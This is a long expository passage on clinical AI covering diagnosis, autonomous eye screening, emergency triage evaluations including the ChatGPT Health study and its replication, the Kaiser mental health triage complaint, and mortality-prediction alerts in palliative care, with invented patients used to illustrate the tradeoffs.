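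*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a related system, Decision2Care, that makes the ranking of possible illnesses easier to see. After every action, the system gives a probability for each disease on its list and for "other". It keeps investigating until it selects a final diagnosis, and only then considers each category of drug and procedure in turn.

After the first questions to a man with severe stomach pain, an AI diagnostic system might put an inflamed gallbladder at 45%, pancreatitis at 30%, appendicitis at 15% and everything else at 10%. If a blood test then shows a very high level of a pancreatic enzyme, pancreatitis might rise to 85%. That may be enough to start fluids and pain relief, but not enough to justify an operation that would harm him if he had something else. Further testing, such as a scan, would take time and might carry risks. Deciding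 when to stop testing therefore involves a value judgement, as does choosing the risk level at which to flag a patient.

In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the hospital physician Rajiva Gupta reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy on 311 of the cases was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. That is a difference of about 30 patients. NDTV's *AI matches and even beats doctors in some medical tasks* gives MIRA's figure as 87.1%. The results also varied by illness. According to pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, MIRA's accuracy across eight conditions was similar to that of two groups of physicians and better on some, notably pancreatitis.

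The physicians worked through the cases with the same tools, which made the comparison fair in one important respect. But they could not examine anyone, and a good doctor learns from a patient's colour, breathing and manner. The virtual patients could report only what clinicians had thought worth recording, so part of the work of taking a history was already done. The test also covered only eight conditions, far fewer than an emergency doctor has to consider. The computational biologist Alfonso Valencia, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, stresses that MIRA is a research development, not a system hospitals use.

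None of this is much reason to doubt that software can diagnose well. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA ran on a base model that was already outdated when the study appeared. A newer one would probably do better on the same cases. But the simulation cannot show how much of the advantage would remain with patients who forget things, contradict themselves or arrive with two illnesses at once.

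### Better diagnoses in Kenya, but no clear gain for patients

A randomised trial in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu did involve real patients. Many of Kenya's primary care clinics depend on clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. At Penda Health, a private network of clinics, a tool called AI Consult checks an officer's notes as she types them. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The officer can accept the advice, change it or ignore it.

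Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits the tool with helping her find something she would otherwise have missed. She referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medicine.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied how often such help changes what happens to patients. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Experienced family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When the officer had the tool, the odds that the physicians judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher.

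Yet treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

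The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Most patients in the trial had infections or fevers, many of which clear up within two weeks whatever the diagnosis.

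The notes may also have improved more than the care did, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The experts rated 918 of 1,000 outputs with red alerts as safe and appropriate, but the officers had followed only 195 completely and another 573 in part. Most patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure did not start treatment. The share who did was 17% in the group with the tool and 24% in the group without it, a difference that chance could explain.

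Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* recounts an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda clinics, which found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Anyone who saw only those figures would probably have expected healthier patients. Agweyu and colleagues also caution that their own results apply to one version of one model, in clinics that already audited their care. A newer model might do better, and so might the same tool in a clinic with lower standards.

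### Why software can screen eyes on its own

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images, which no clinician has to interpret. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* explains that, if the images are clear enough, the software reports either that it has detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should return for screening in 12 months.

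The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease. Researchers compared the software's results with expert grading of wider, three-dimensional photographs and detailed retinal scans. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the software could use the images of 96.1% of patients. About 24% of participants had more than mild retinal disease. In 1,000 such patients with usable images, the software would refer about 208 people correctly and about 71 needlessly. It would miss about 30 people with more than mild disease, who would be advised to return in a year.

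These figures are good but not exceptional, and the specificity is well below that of AI-supported mammography. The design of the task did much more than accuracy to make autonomy acceptable. The software answers one question about one disease, and it can reject an image it cannot read. Experts with better equipment can examine the same eyes, so the researchers could set minimum sensitivity and specificity before the trial and then check whether the software met them.

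Referral limits the damage from a false alarm, because a specialist examines the eye before anyone treats it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* therefore describes the system as screening rather than final diagnosis. It adds that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. A patient with a false negative has less protection, because it may be a year before anyone looks at her eyes again. That risk is easier to accept because the disease usually develops slowly and many patients would otherwise have no examination at all. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial in which every young person offered the autonomous test at a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral.

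But referral helps only patients who go, and many don't, even when they get their results immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who received an immediate AI result attended their specialist appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a person to grade the images.

| System | What it has to answer | Who acts on the answer | What researchers compared it with |
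|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara in MASAI | How suspicious is this mammogram? | One or two radiologists | Cancers found at screening or within two years |
| MIRA | What is wrong, and what should staff do? | Nobody, as the patients were virtual | Records of real emergency patients |
| AI Consult | Is there a problem in these notes? | The clinical officer | Expert review, and patients' health after 14 days |
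| IDx-DR | Does this patient have more than mild retinal disease? | An eye specialist, if the result is positive | Expert grading of better images |

Mammography shares most of the features that made autonomous AI acceptable in eye screening. Lyth and colleagues modelled a programme in which software alone would clear every mammogram scoring 7 or less. They assumed that it would detect 9% fewer cancers, which at their model's detection rate means about one more missed cancer for every 1,800 women screened. A two-year delay in finding breast cancer can be fatal, whereas a patient with early retinal disease can often wait. Whether saving radiologists' time justifies the additional missed cancers depends on what else they would do with that time, so it cannot be decided from the classifier's accuracy alone.

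### One diagnosis and three defensible plans

Mr Varga, another invented patient, is 74. A biopsy has shown pancreatic cancer, and scans show that it has spread to his liver. The software, the pathologist and the oncologist agree on this diagnosis, and they are right. He and his doctors have not yet decided on management, meaning everything they do about the illness. His oncologist offers three plans, each of which includes palliative care. The figures below are invented averages.

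| Plan | Months of life | Months well enough for ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Strong chemotherapy | 11 | 5 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 8 | 6 |
| No chemotherapy | 5 | 4 |

Suppose Mr Varga values a month of illness at some fraction, *w*, of a good month. No scan or biopsy can reveal *w*, but it determines which treatment is better for him. Strong chemotherapy is worth 5 + 6*w* good months to him and the milder kind 6 + 2*w*, so the two are equal when *w* is a quarter. Strong chemotherapy is better if he would gladly accept sick months for more time with his family, and the milder kind is better if he regards those months as worth almost nothing.

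Refusing chemotherapy is never the best option by this calculation, but he could still reasonably refuse it. His granddaughter may be getting married in six weeks, and he may care more about being well that day than about any outcome in the table. He may also be unable to afford the drugs. Gupta likewise writes that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether treatment is "affordable, tolerable, or even wanted".

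AI can help with management as well as diagnosis. AMIE, a Google system that researchers tested over several simulated visits, also plans tests and treatment. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, reports that AMIE scored 58% on difficult questions about medicines, while primary care doctors who could look up the answers scored 48%. Some software can manage treatment without a clinician approving each step. Gupta mentions UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, within targets and limits that a clinician has set. The patient and clinician have already agreed on the goal of the insulin treatment, and the software works out how to reach it.

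For Mr Varga, software could similarly check which drugs are safe with his other medicines and estimate the side effects of each plan. His choice between the plans, though, has no correct answer, and this is also a problem for tests of medical AI. TU Dresden describes MIRA's treatment decisions as consistent with guidelines, which is a sensible standard when the patient shares the guideline's aim. But if the guideline for Mr Varga's cancer recommended chemotherapy, a system that helped him refuse it would score lower by that standard.

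His values might have mattered even before the diagnosis. If he had been too frail for chemotherapy, or sure that he did not want it, he could reasonably have declined the biopsy. The biopsy would have put him through pain and a stay in hospital to make the diagnosis more certain, without changing his care.

### Who should tell the patient

Before Mr Varga can choose, he has to be told that he has a cancer that will probably kill him within a year, and software could tell him. If the hospital posts his biopsy report online, he might paste it into a chatbot before any doctor has called him. Gupta notes that patients already ask AI at home whether a diagnosis is correct. A chatbot can explain the report in his own language, at any hour and as many times as he likes. He may not find the software cold, since more than a third of the hospital patients in the experiment described earlier preferred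 a virtual nurse.

The stronger reason for having a person tell Mr Varga is what he will need next. The eye-screening software can deliver its own result because the next step is obvious, an appointment with a specialist. But Mr Varga will want to know how certain the diagnosis is, whether anything can be done, and whether he will be in pain. A stranger reading the report from a screen would offer him little more than the software does, so whoever tells him should be able to order another test if he doubts the result, prescribe something that evening and see him again the following week. That is normally the doctor who will be responsible for his treatment.

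The doctor can also find out how much Mr Varga wants to know before she tells him. He may want the average survival figure, or only to hear what happens next. His son may have asked the staff to keep the diagnosis from him, perhaps out of love, and a chatbot connected to his record could reveal it in answer to a question about his tablets. Someone who knows the family has to ask Mr Varga himself what he wants to hear and whom he wants in the room.

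If Mr Varga has to wait two weeks to see the oncologist, he loses a noticeable part of the time he has left, and he will probably guess that something is wrong. Software can shorten the wait by alerting the oncologist as soon as the pathologist reports, and after the appointment it can help Mr Varga go over what she said. Reading the report tonight instead of waiting is a reasonable choice for a competent adult. If he does, the hospital should make sure that someone who can discuss his treatment rings him in the morning.

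## Emergency triage: ranking patients by urgency

Mr Varga's doctors had a biopsy result and several days to discuss it, but a triage nurse in an emergency department has a few minutes with each patient and usually no diagnosis. She doesn't need one yet, because her task is to judge how soon a doctor must see the patient and what could happen while they wait.

### From a complaint to a place in the queue

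Ms Adeyemi, also invented, is 34 and has asthma. She walks up to the desk at seven in the evening and says her chest has felt tight since lunch and her inhaler has stopped helping. The nurse checks her colour and whether she can finish a sentence. She then measures Ms Adeyemi's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and asks about earlier attacks.

Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index to convert such findings into one of five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving treatment at once. Level 2 is for those at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many kinds of test and treatment she expects them to need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. Before settling on level 3, she checks the vital signs again, since a fast pulse or breathing rate may justify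 level 2.

Ms Adeyemi will probably need a nebulised drug and a chest X-ray, so she is at least a level 3. She is also breathing 26 times a minute, and under the index the nurse can choose whether to move her up to level 2 for that. Either level puts Ms Adeyemi ahead of a man with a sprained ankle who arrived an hour earlier.

Software could affect her place in the queue at several points. If she had rung for an ambulance, a program could have analysed the call and suggested a priority to the call handler. At home, she might have asked a chatbot whether to go to the emergency department. A model at the triage desk could propose an urgency level from the nurse's notes and measurements, and another could recalculate it while she waited, since the first level may be wrong an hour later. EU law classes software that sorts emergency calls or emergency patients as high-risk.

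As with Mrs Dekker's prognosis, it matters a great deal which outcome the software forecasts. A county council in southern Sweden developed a model that estimates the risk of unexpected death within 30 days of an emergency visit. For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* (2023), Petersson, Vincent and colleagues interviewed 18 managers, doctors and nurses there before any of them had used the model. They write that mortality prediction could help staff treat the most urgent patients early, decide whom to admit, and identify people who need end-of-life care.

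Urgency depends on how much harm waiting would do, which a forecast of death does not measure. A frail man may have a high risk of dying within a month but lose nothing by waiting two hours, whereas Ms Adeyemi needs treatment tonight and, if she gets it, will almost certainly be alive in a month. A model trained on old records could learn that asthma attacks are low-risk, because hospitals treated those patients quickly and they survived.

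Some of the optimism about AI in emergency care comes from papers that did not test it. Lim and colleagues reviewed 33 papers, of which 19 were mostly positive and none was mostly negative, but only three developed a tool or analysed its performance.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than her condition requires, and over-triage means rating her as more urgent. Ms Adeyemi may sit in the waiting room until she is too tired to breathe properly if the nurse under-triages her. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, because it puts someone who could have waited ahead of them.

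Suppose 40 patients are waiting and four of them have an emergency nobody has recognised. Four doctors each see a new patient every 15 minutes. Software estimates every patient's risk and moves those above a threshold to the front of the queue. For simplicity, nobody else arrives, and the doctors see patients within each group in random order.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
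| Patients flagged | 8 | 20 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average wait if flagged | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average wait if not flagged | 82.5 minutes | 105 minutes |

Lowering the threshold cuts the fourth emergency patient's expected wait from 82.5 minutes to 30. But the other three now wait 30 minutes on average instead of 7.5, because 16 false alarms share the front of the queue with them. The four patients' expected waits add up to 105 minutes under the higher threshold and 120 under the lower one. If every minute of delay does equal harm, the higher threshold is slightly better, even though it misses one emergency. If half an hour is tolerable and 80 minutes may be fatal, the lower threshold is clearly better. Flagging all 40 patients would miss nobody, but the emergencies would then wait 67.5 minutes on average, the same as without triage.

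Researchers can study how quickly each kind of emergency gets worse, but even complete knowledge of that would not determine where to set the threshold for flagging patients. A hospital might learn that a lower threshold prevents one death a year but makes thousands of other patients wait over 20 minutes longer, many of them in pain. Some of those patients would leave untreated. Someone has to decide whether preventing the death justifies these harms. The answer may also change with staffing, since on a quiet morning with enough doctors, flagging 20 patients might delay hardly anyone. A developer who sets one threshold for every hospital is therefore making this decision for hospitals with very different queues.

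### When treating one person means leaving another

In an ordinary emergency department, triage changes the order in which patients are treated, but nearly all of them are treated eventually. After a train crash, there may be one paramedic and thirty injured people. Rescuers often use a method called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). They first ask everyone who can walk to move to one side. They then spend less than a minute on each remaining person, checking breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple instruction. If someone is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. If the person still does not breathe, the rescuer tags them as dead or beyond help and moves on.

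The same man would be a level 1 in a hospital, with a whole team trying to revive him. At the crash, the attempt could occupy the only paramedic for 20 minutes while two other people bled to death. His condition is the same in both places, but at the crash the paramedic has to consider who else she could treat in that time.

Software with sensors could follow the pulse and breathing of all thirty people at once, which no paramedic can do. But to rank them, it needs a rule about whom to leave. Suppose one person would have a 50% chance of survival after 20 minutes of treatment, and two others would each have a 30% chance after ten minutes. Without treatment, all three will die. Treating the pair saves 0.6 lives on average and treating the one saves 0.5, so a rule that maximises survivors favours the pair, though a modest error in the forecasts would reverse the ranking. Someone who thinks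 each person should have an equal chance of rescue might toss a coin instead.

One good reason to agree on the triage rule before a disaster, as with rules for allocating ventilators, is that people can then debate it without knowing who will benefit. Paramedics still need the authority to depart from the ranking, for instance if a man tagged as beyond help takes a breath.

Lim and colleagues suggest that urgency may justify more flexible standards for emergency AI, while high stakes may call for stricter ones. A mass-casualty incident is both urgent and high-stakes. The case for flexibility is strong when no more paramedics are available, because even fallible software may save lives. It is much weaker in a hospital that could have assigned another nurse to triage.

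### What the ChatGPT Health test measured

Patients can consult a chatbot before they see a nurse. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the first independent safety evaluation appeared the following month. The researchers wrote 60 cases, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The team then presented each case to the chatbot under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

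The chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but 52% of its answers on cases counted as emergencies underestimated the urgency. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its alerts for a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

The chatbot also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. This would not necessarily fill emergency departments, because the chatbot sent none of the patients without an emergency there, Healthcare Brew (2026) reports. It told them, for example, to book a doctor's appointment when they only needed to rest at home.

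OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the chatbot. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that it is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The test had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and had not allowed it to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% under-triage rate came from only four of the 60 cases, the only ones for which "emergency department now" was the sole acceptable answer. Two described asthma and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each case was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 rated the urgency too low, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma.

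The researchers then gave the original cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. With the original instructions, the six models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17% of answers. The rate was 50% when a patient described the same facts in ordinary language and the models replied freely, and 21% when the models had to answer that same message with one letter.

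Every free-text "miss" was a recommendation that the scorers placed at "within 24 to 48 hours", one level too low. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. That is reasonable advice for the start of a conversation, but the patient cannot report her readings in a test that ends after one reply. Free text can also raise the score. On a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text attempts.

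The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail someone with an emergency. But the replication does not show that chatbots are safe. The models' free-text answers were correct 85% of the time when the case included measurements such as blood test results, but only 73% when it did not, and patients at home often have no such measurements. The models also scored poorly in every format on the asthma case that gave only symptoms. The physician who audited the answers disputed that immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses of her inhaler. If a chatbot had told Ms Adeyemi at lunchtime to seek care "today", doctors might have disagreed about whether that was soon enough.

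Fraile Navarro and colleagues also told the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needs to be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90% in a single run, the highest accuracy in the study. This suggests that some errors come from confusing seriousness with urgency, though one run is weak evidence.

Neither study had nurses answer the same cases, so neither shows whether a telephone advice line would have done better. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians currently do it better than AI.

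### Keeping a clinician in charge

The simplest way to keep a nurse in charge at the desk is to have software suggest a level and let her choose it. A hospital could also let software raise a patient's level but never lower it without a nurse's agreement. This protects patients like Ms Adeyemi from a mistaken "low risk" score but, like a lower threshold, it lengthens the urgent queue whenever a patient's level is raised needlessly. Repeat assessment also needs a person, since an alert from the waiting room is useless if no nurse is free to respond.

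In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) complained to state and federal regulators about the "E-Visit" tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group. Kaiser's Northern California members can use the tool for anxiety and depression, and they get their first recommendation without speaking to a clinician. According to the union, before 2023 licensed therapists spent 10 to 15 minutes on the telephone with each new patient, asked about self-harm and decided what care the patient needed. The tool asks 15 multiple-choice questions and recommends care within seconds. The complaint includes four test runs of the tool.

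| Depression score (of 24) | Anxiety score (of 21) | What the tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps, classes or the local clinic's contact details |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | The same virtual therapy |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, or therapy with Kaiser |

The union objects that a depression score of 9 counts as mild and 10 as moderate, although the two patients may be almost equally ill, but in its own tests mild and moderate scores led to the same offer. The last row is more worrying, because the tool gave no indication of how soon a patient with the highest possible scores on both scales should see anyone. The tool uses eight of the nine questions in a standard depression questionnaire and omits the one about thoughts of death or self-harm. Its opening page instead directs people with such thoughts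 to ring their local clinic.

Kaiser rejects the union's account. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract fight over AI*, it said that therapists and union representatives had contributed to the tool's development, and that every screen shows a number for reaching a live person. It also said that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, which remain with licensed professionals. Kaiser gave no further details of the technology, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Kaiser had said in an earlier blog post that a health professional reviews patients' answers and that members receive a reply within four hours. The union argues that nobody could review the answers in the seconds its tests took.

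A fixed scoring rule can also send a sick person to the wrong place, so whether the tool counts as AI matters less than Kaiser suggests. The union says that California law defines triage as an assessment through communication with a qualified health professional. If no clinician sees the answers before the recommendation appears, the tool is autonomous in the sense used here, and the telephone number gives patients a way to appeal, which helps only those who realise they need one. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist and member of the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that people with depression commonly minimise their symptoms. Another therapist, in KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* (2026), doubted that a questionnaire could recognise mania.

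Marcucci-Morris also says that her patients now arrive with much more severe symptoms because the new system wrongly judged that they could wait. Her experience is a good reason to investigate, but it comes from one clinician during a long contract dispute. Kaiser says that members wait six days on average for a non-urgent appointment and get urgent ones within 48 hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*. Those figures cover waits after triage has labelled a patient urgent or non-urgent, so they don't show whether the label was right.

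In September, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). California's Department of Managed Health Care is investigating the complaint. The department could check whether the tool under-triages patients by counting how many needed emergency care soon after the tool offered them an app or a routine appointment, and comparing the result with that for similar patients whom therapists had assessed by telephone.

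## Forecasting death: palliative care and the withdrawal of life support

A forecast of death can help an oncologist decide which of next week's patients to talk to about dying, though it is a poor guide to which emergency patient a doctor should see first. Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of what they want, partly because their doctors expect them to live longer than they do. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, cite research in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of their patients who would die within 6 to 12 months.

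A hospital could also consult such a forecast about Mrs Dekker, who is still on a ventilator. But a forecast may need to be far more reliable to justify stopping life support than to start a conversation.

### From a patient's records to an alert

Forecasting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, and the models predict outcomes from 30 days to 15 months ahead. Many of them use decision trees. To build one, a developer needs past patients' records and the dates of any deaths. Software then uses the records to find the yes-or-no questions that best separate the patients who died from those who lived, such as whether the cancer had spread or the patient had recently been in hospital.

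Each route through the questions ends in a group of similar past patients. If Mr Varga, the man with pancreatic cancer, is in a group of 200 people of whom 70 died within 180 days, his estimated risk of dying in that time is 35%. Chance can easily distort a single tree's estimate, so a model may average the results of several hundred trees.

None of this explains why anyone died. Patients who had a particular scan may have died more often because doctors order that scan when they are already worried. The scan then helps to predict death, but the estimate partly reflects what earlier doctors believed and did, including any decision to stop treatment.

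Manz and colleagues tested a model at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. Every Thursday morning, it estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then received a list of up to six of their own patients who had the highest risks, all at least 10%. The list described them as people who might benefit from a "serious illness conversation", a structured discussion of what a patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. Clinicians got a text reminder on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out of it or had held such a conversation in the previous two months.

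A threshold of 10% is low. Of 100 patients with exactly that risk, 90 would be alive six months later, although the typical patient above the threshold had a risk of about 35%. By contrast, a planned trial of palliative care in 48 American hospitals, described in a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, will enrol only patients with at least a 70% predicted risk of dying within a year. A high threshold saves staff time, but it leaves out many people who will die within the year.

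### Why 39% is enough for a conversation

Suppose a hospital runs a mortality model on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will die within the forecast period. The model has a sensitivity of 60%, so it flags 300 of the 500 who will die. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,500 who will live, or 475 people. Of the 775 flagged patients, 39% die within the period.

The Pennsylvania model performed much like this invented one. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports how many patients in each group had died by the end of the study. The two shares in the last rows are calculated from those counts.

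| | Invented hospital | Pennsylvania clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 20,506 |
| Deaths | 500 | 1,417 |
| Patients flagged | 775 | 2,261 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 300 (39%) | 795 (35%) |
| Deaths among other patients | 200 (2%) | 622 (3%) |
| Share of deaths flagged (sensitivity) | 60% | 56% |
| Share of survivors not flagged (specificity) | 95% | 92% |

If doctors talk to all 775 flagged patients, the 300 who will die can have the conversation while they can still choose how to spend their remaining time. The other 475 will have it earlier than they needed to, and some will go home frightened. But they can ask questions and later change their minds about anything they said. Because 475 patients survive and 300 die, the policy does more good than harm if the benefit to each dying patient is more than about 1.6 times the harm to each survivor. Most people would probably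 accept that the benefit is that large.

If all 10,000 patients depended on life support and the hospital stopped it whenever the model flagged someone, the policy would spare 300 dying patients some days or weeks of treatment that could not save them, but it would kill 475 people who would otherwise have lived. The same arithmetic would justify the policy only if losing one's life were less than two-thirds as bad as enduring the extra treatment.

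Raising the threshold reduces the number of such deaths but does not eliminate them. Even if 95% of flagged patients would die, one in twenty could recover, and Mrs Dekker might want to take that chance.

A high risk of death can also be a reason to treat someone more aggressively. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial in which software warned doctors about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of dying. The doctors gave these patients more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients whose doctors received no warning. The true benefit could be much smaller, because there were few such deaths, but the trial shows that it would be dangerous to treat every high-risk flag as a sign that a patient is beyond help.

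### What the alerts changed

The Pennsylvania clinics began using the alerts in random order, a few weeks apart, so the researchers could compare appointments with and without them. Over 40 weeks, clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation at 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients when the alerts were on and 3.4% when they were off. Even with the alerts, about 86% of these appointments passed without a recorded conversation. Manz and colleagues suggest several reasons, including lack of time, conversations not recorded in the right place, and patients whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk.

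The alerts may also have reduced the use of cancer drugs near death. Among patients who died, 7.5% of those in the alert group had received these drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 10.4% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the date, the odds of receiving such late treatment were 75% lower with the alerts. That reduction is much larger than the raw figures show, and only 24 people in the comparison group had received such late treatment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The alerts made no clear difference to how many patients entered intensive care near the end, died in hospital or enrolled in a hospice.

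In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) went further than reminding doctors. They studied 562 people with advanced lung or digestive cancers at 15 clinics in Tennessee. Their algorithm scored each patient's need for palliative care, rather than forecasting death, using criteria adapted from national guidelines. Research staff checked the records of everyone it selected. At seven of the clinics, the patient's clinician then had 48 hours to cancel the referral and was asked to explain any cancellation. If the clinician did not cancel, a nurse called the patient to offer a visit.

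Clinicians cancelled about one referral in ten, most often because they thought the patient's symptoms were not bad enough. Of the patients who received an offer, 63% accepted it. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at these clinics saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5% at these clinics and 16.1% at the others had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks.

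About the same share of patients died within 24 weeks at the clinics with automatic referral (31%) as at the others (33%). Quality of life did not improve either, but only about half of the patients who answered the first questionnaire answered another at 24 weeks, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

In hospital wards, doctors have been less willing to follow the software. *Recognising dying* describes the Palliative Connect programme, in which a mortality model triggered palliative care consultations. Consultations rose by 74%, and staff recorded 38% more discussions of future care. Yet the doctors in charge accepted only 57% of these triggered consultations. They may have spotted patients who didn't need one, or turned away people whom a specialist could have helped.

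The evidence from intensive care, where Mrs Dekker is, comes from electronic prompts that did not use AI. In *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, doctors who received a prompt about alternatives to the current treatment ordered a switch to comfort care after 3.6 days, compared with 4.5 days under usual care. More of their patients left for a hospice, 10.9% compared with 7.3%. Hospital deaths and length of stay did not change.

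If prompts without AI can do this much, it is fair to ask what the forecasts add. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* tested a simple rule at 11 American hospitals, which ordered a palliative care consultation by default for anyone aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Doctors could cancel the order. Some patients never had the consultation, and Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* mentions limited staff as one possible reason. Even so, more patients went on to a hospice, and mortality did not change.

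In Pennsylvania, conversations with patients below the 10% threshold, who were not on the lists, also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. Because there were so many more of these patients, they had 752 of the conversations held while the alerts were on, compared with 510 for high-risk patients. Clinicians also received weekly emails comparing them with their peers, and Manz and colleagues could not separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the emails and reminders. They suspect that the default reminders had the largest effect. None of these trials compared doctors given a forecast with doctors given a simple rule and the same reminders, so they don't show how much a more accurate model would help.

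*Automated EHR alerts strengthen palliative care access*, a summary of a 2026 meta-analysis by Hou and colleagues, reports similar overall results. Automated alerts had the strongest effects on consultations and records of patients' wishes. Results were weaker for hospice use, intensive care, length of stay and families' distress. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* adds that researchers often report high accuracy for prognostic models but rarely connect it to any change in care, though it describes one trial that increased palliative consultations and reduced hospital readmissions.

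A fall in late cancer treatment is also hard to interpret, because researchers count it only among patients who died. A patient saved by a drug given as a last resort would not appear in the figure. A lower figure could therefore mean that doctors gave less useless treatment, or that they tried fewer long-shot treatments, some of which would have worked. The similar survival in Tennessee makes the first explanation more likely, though a trial of 562 patients could not have detected a small difference in deaths.

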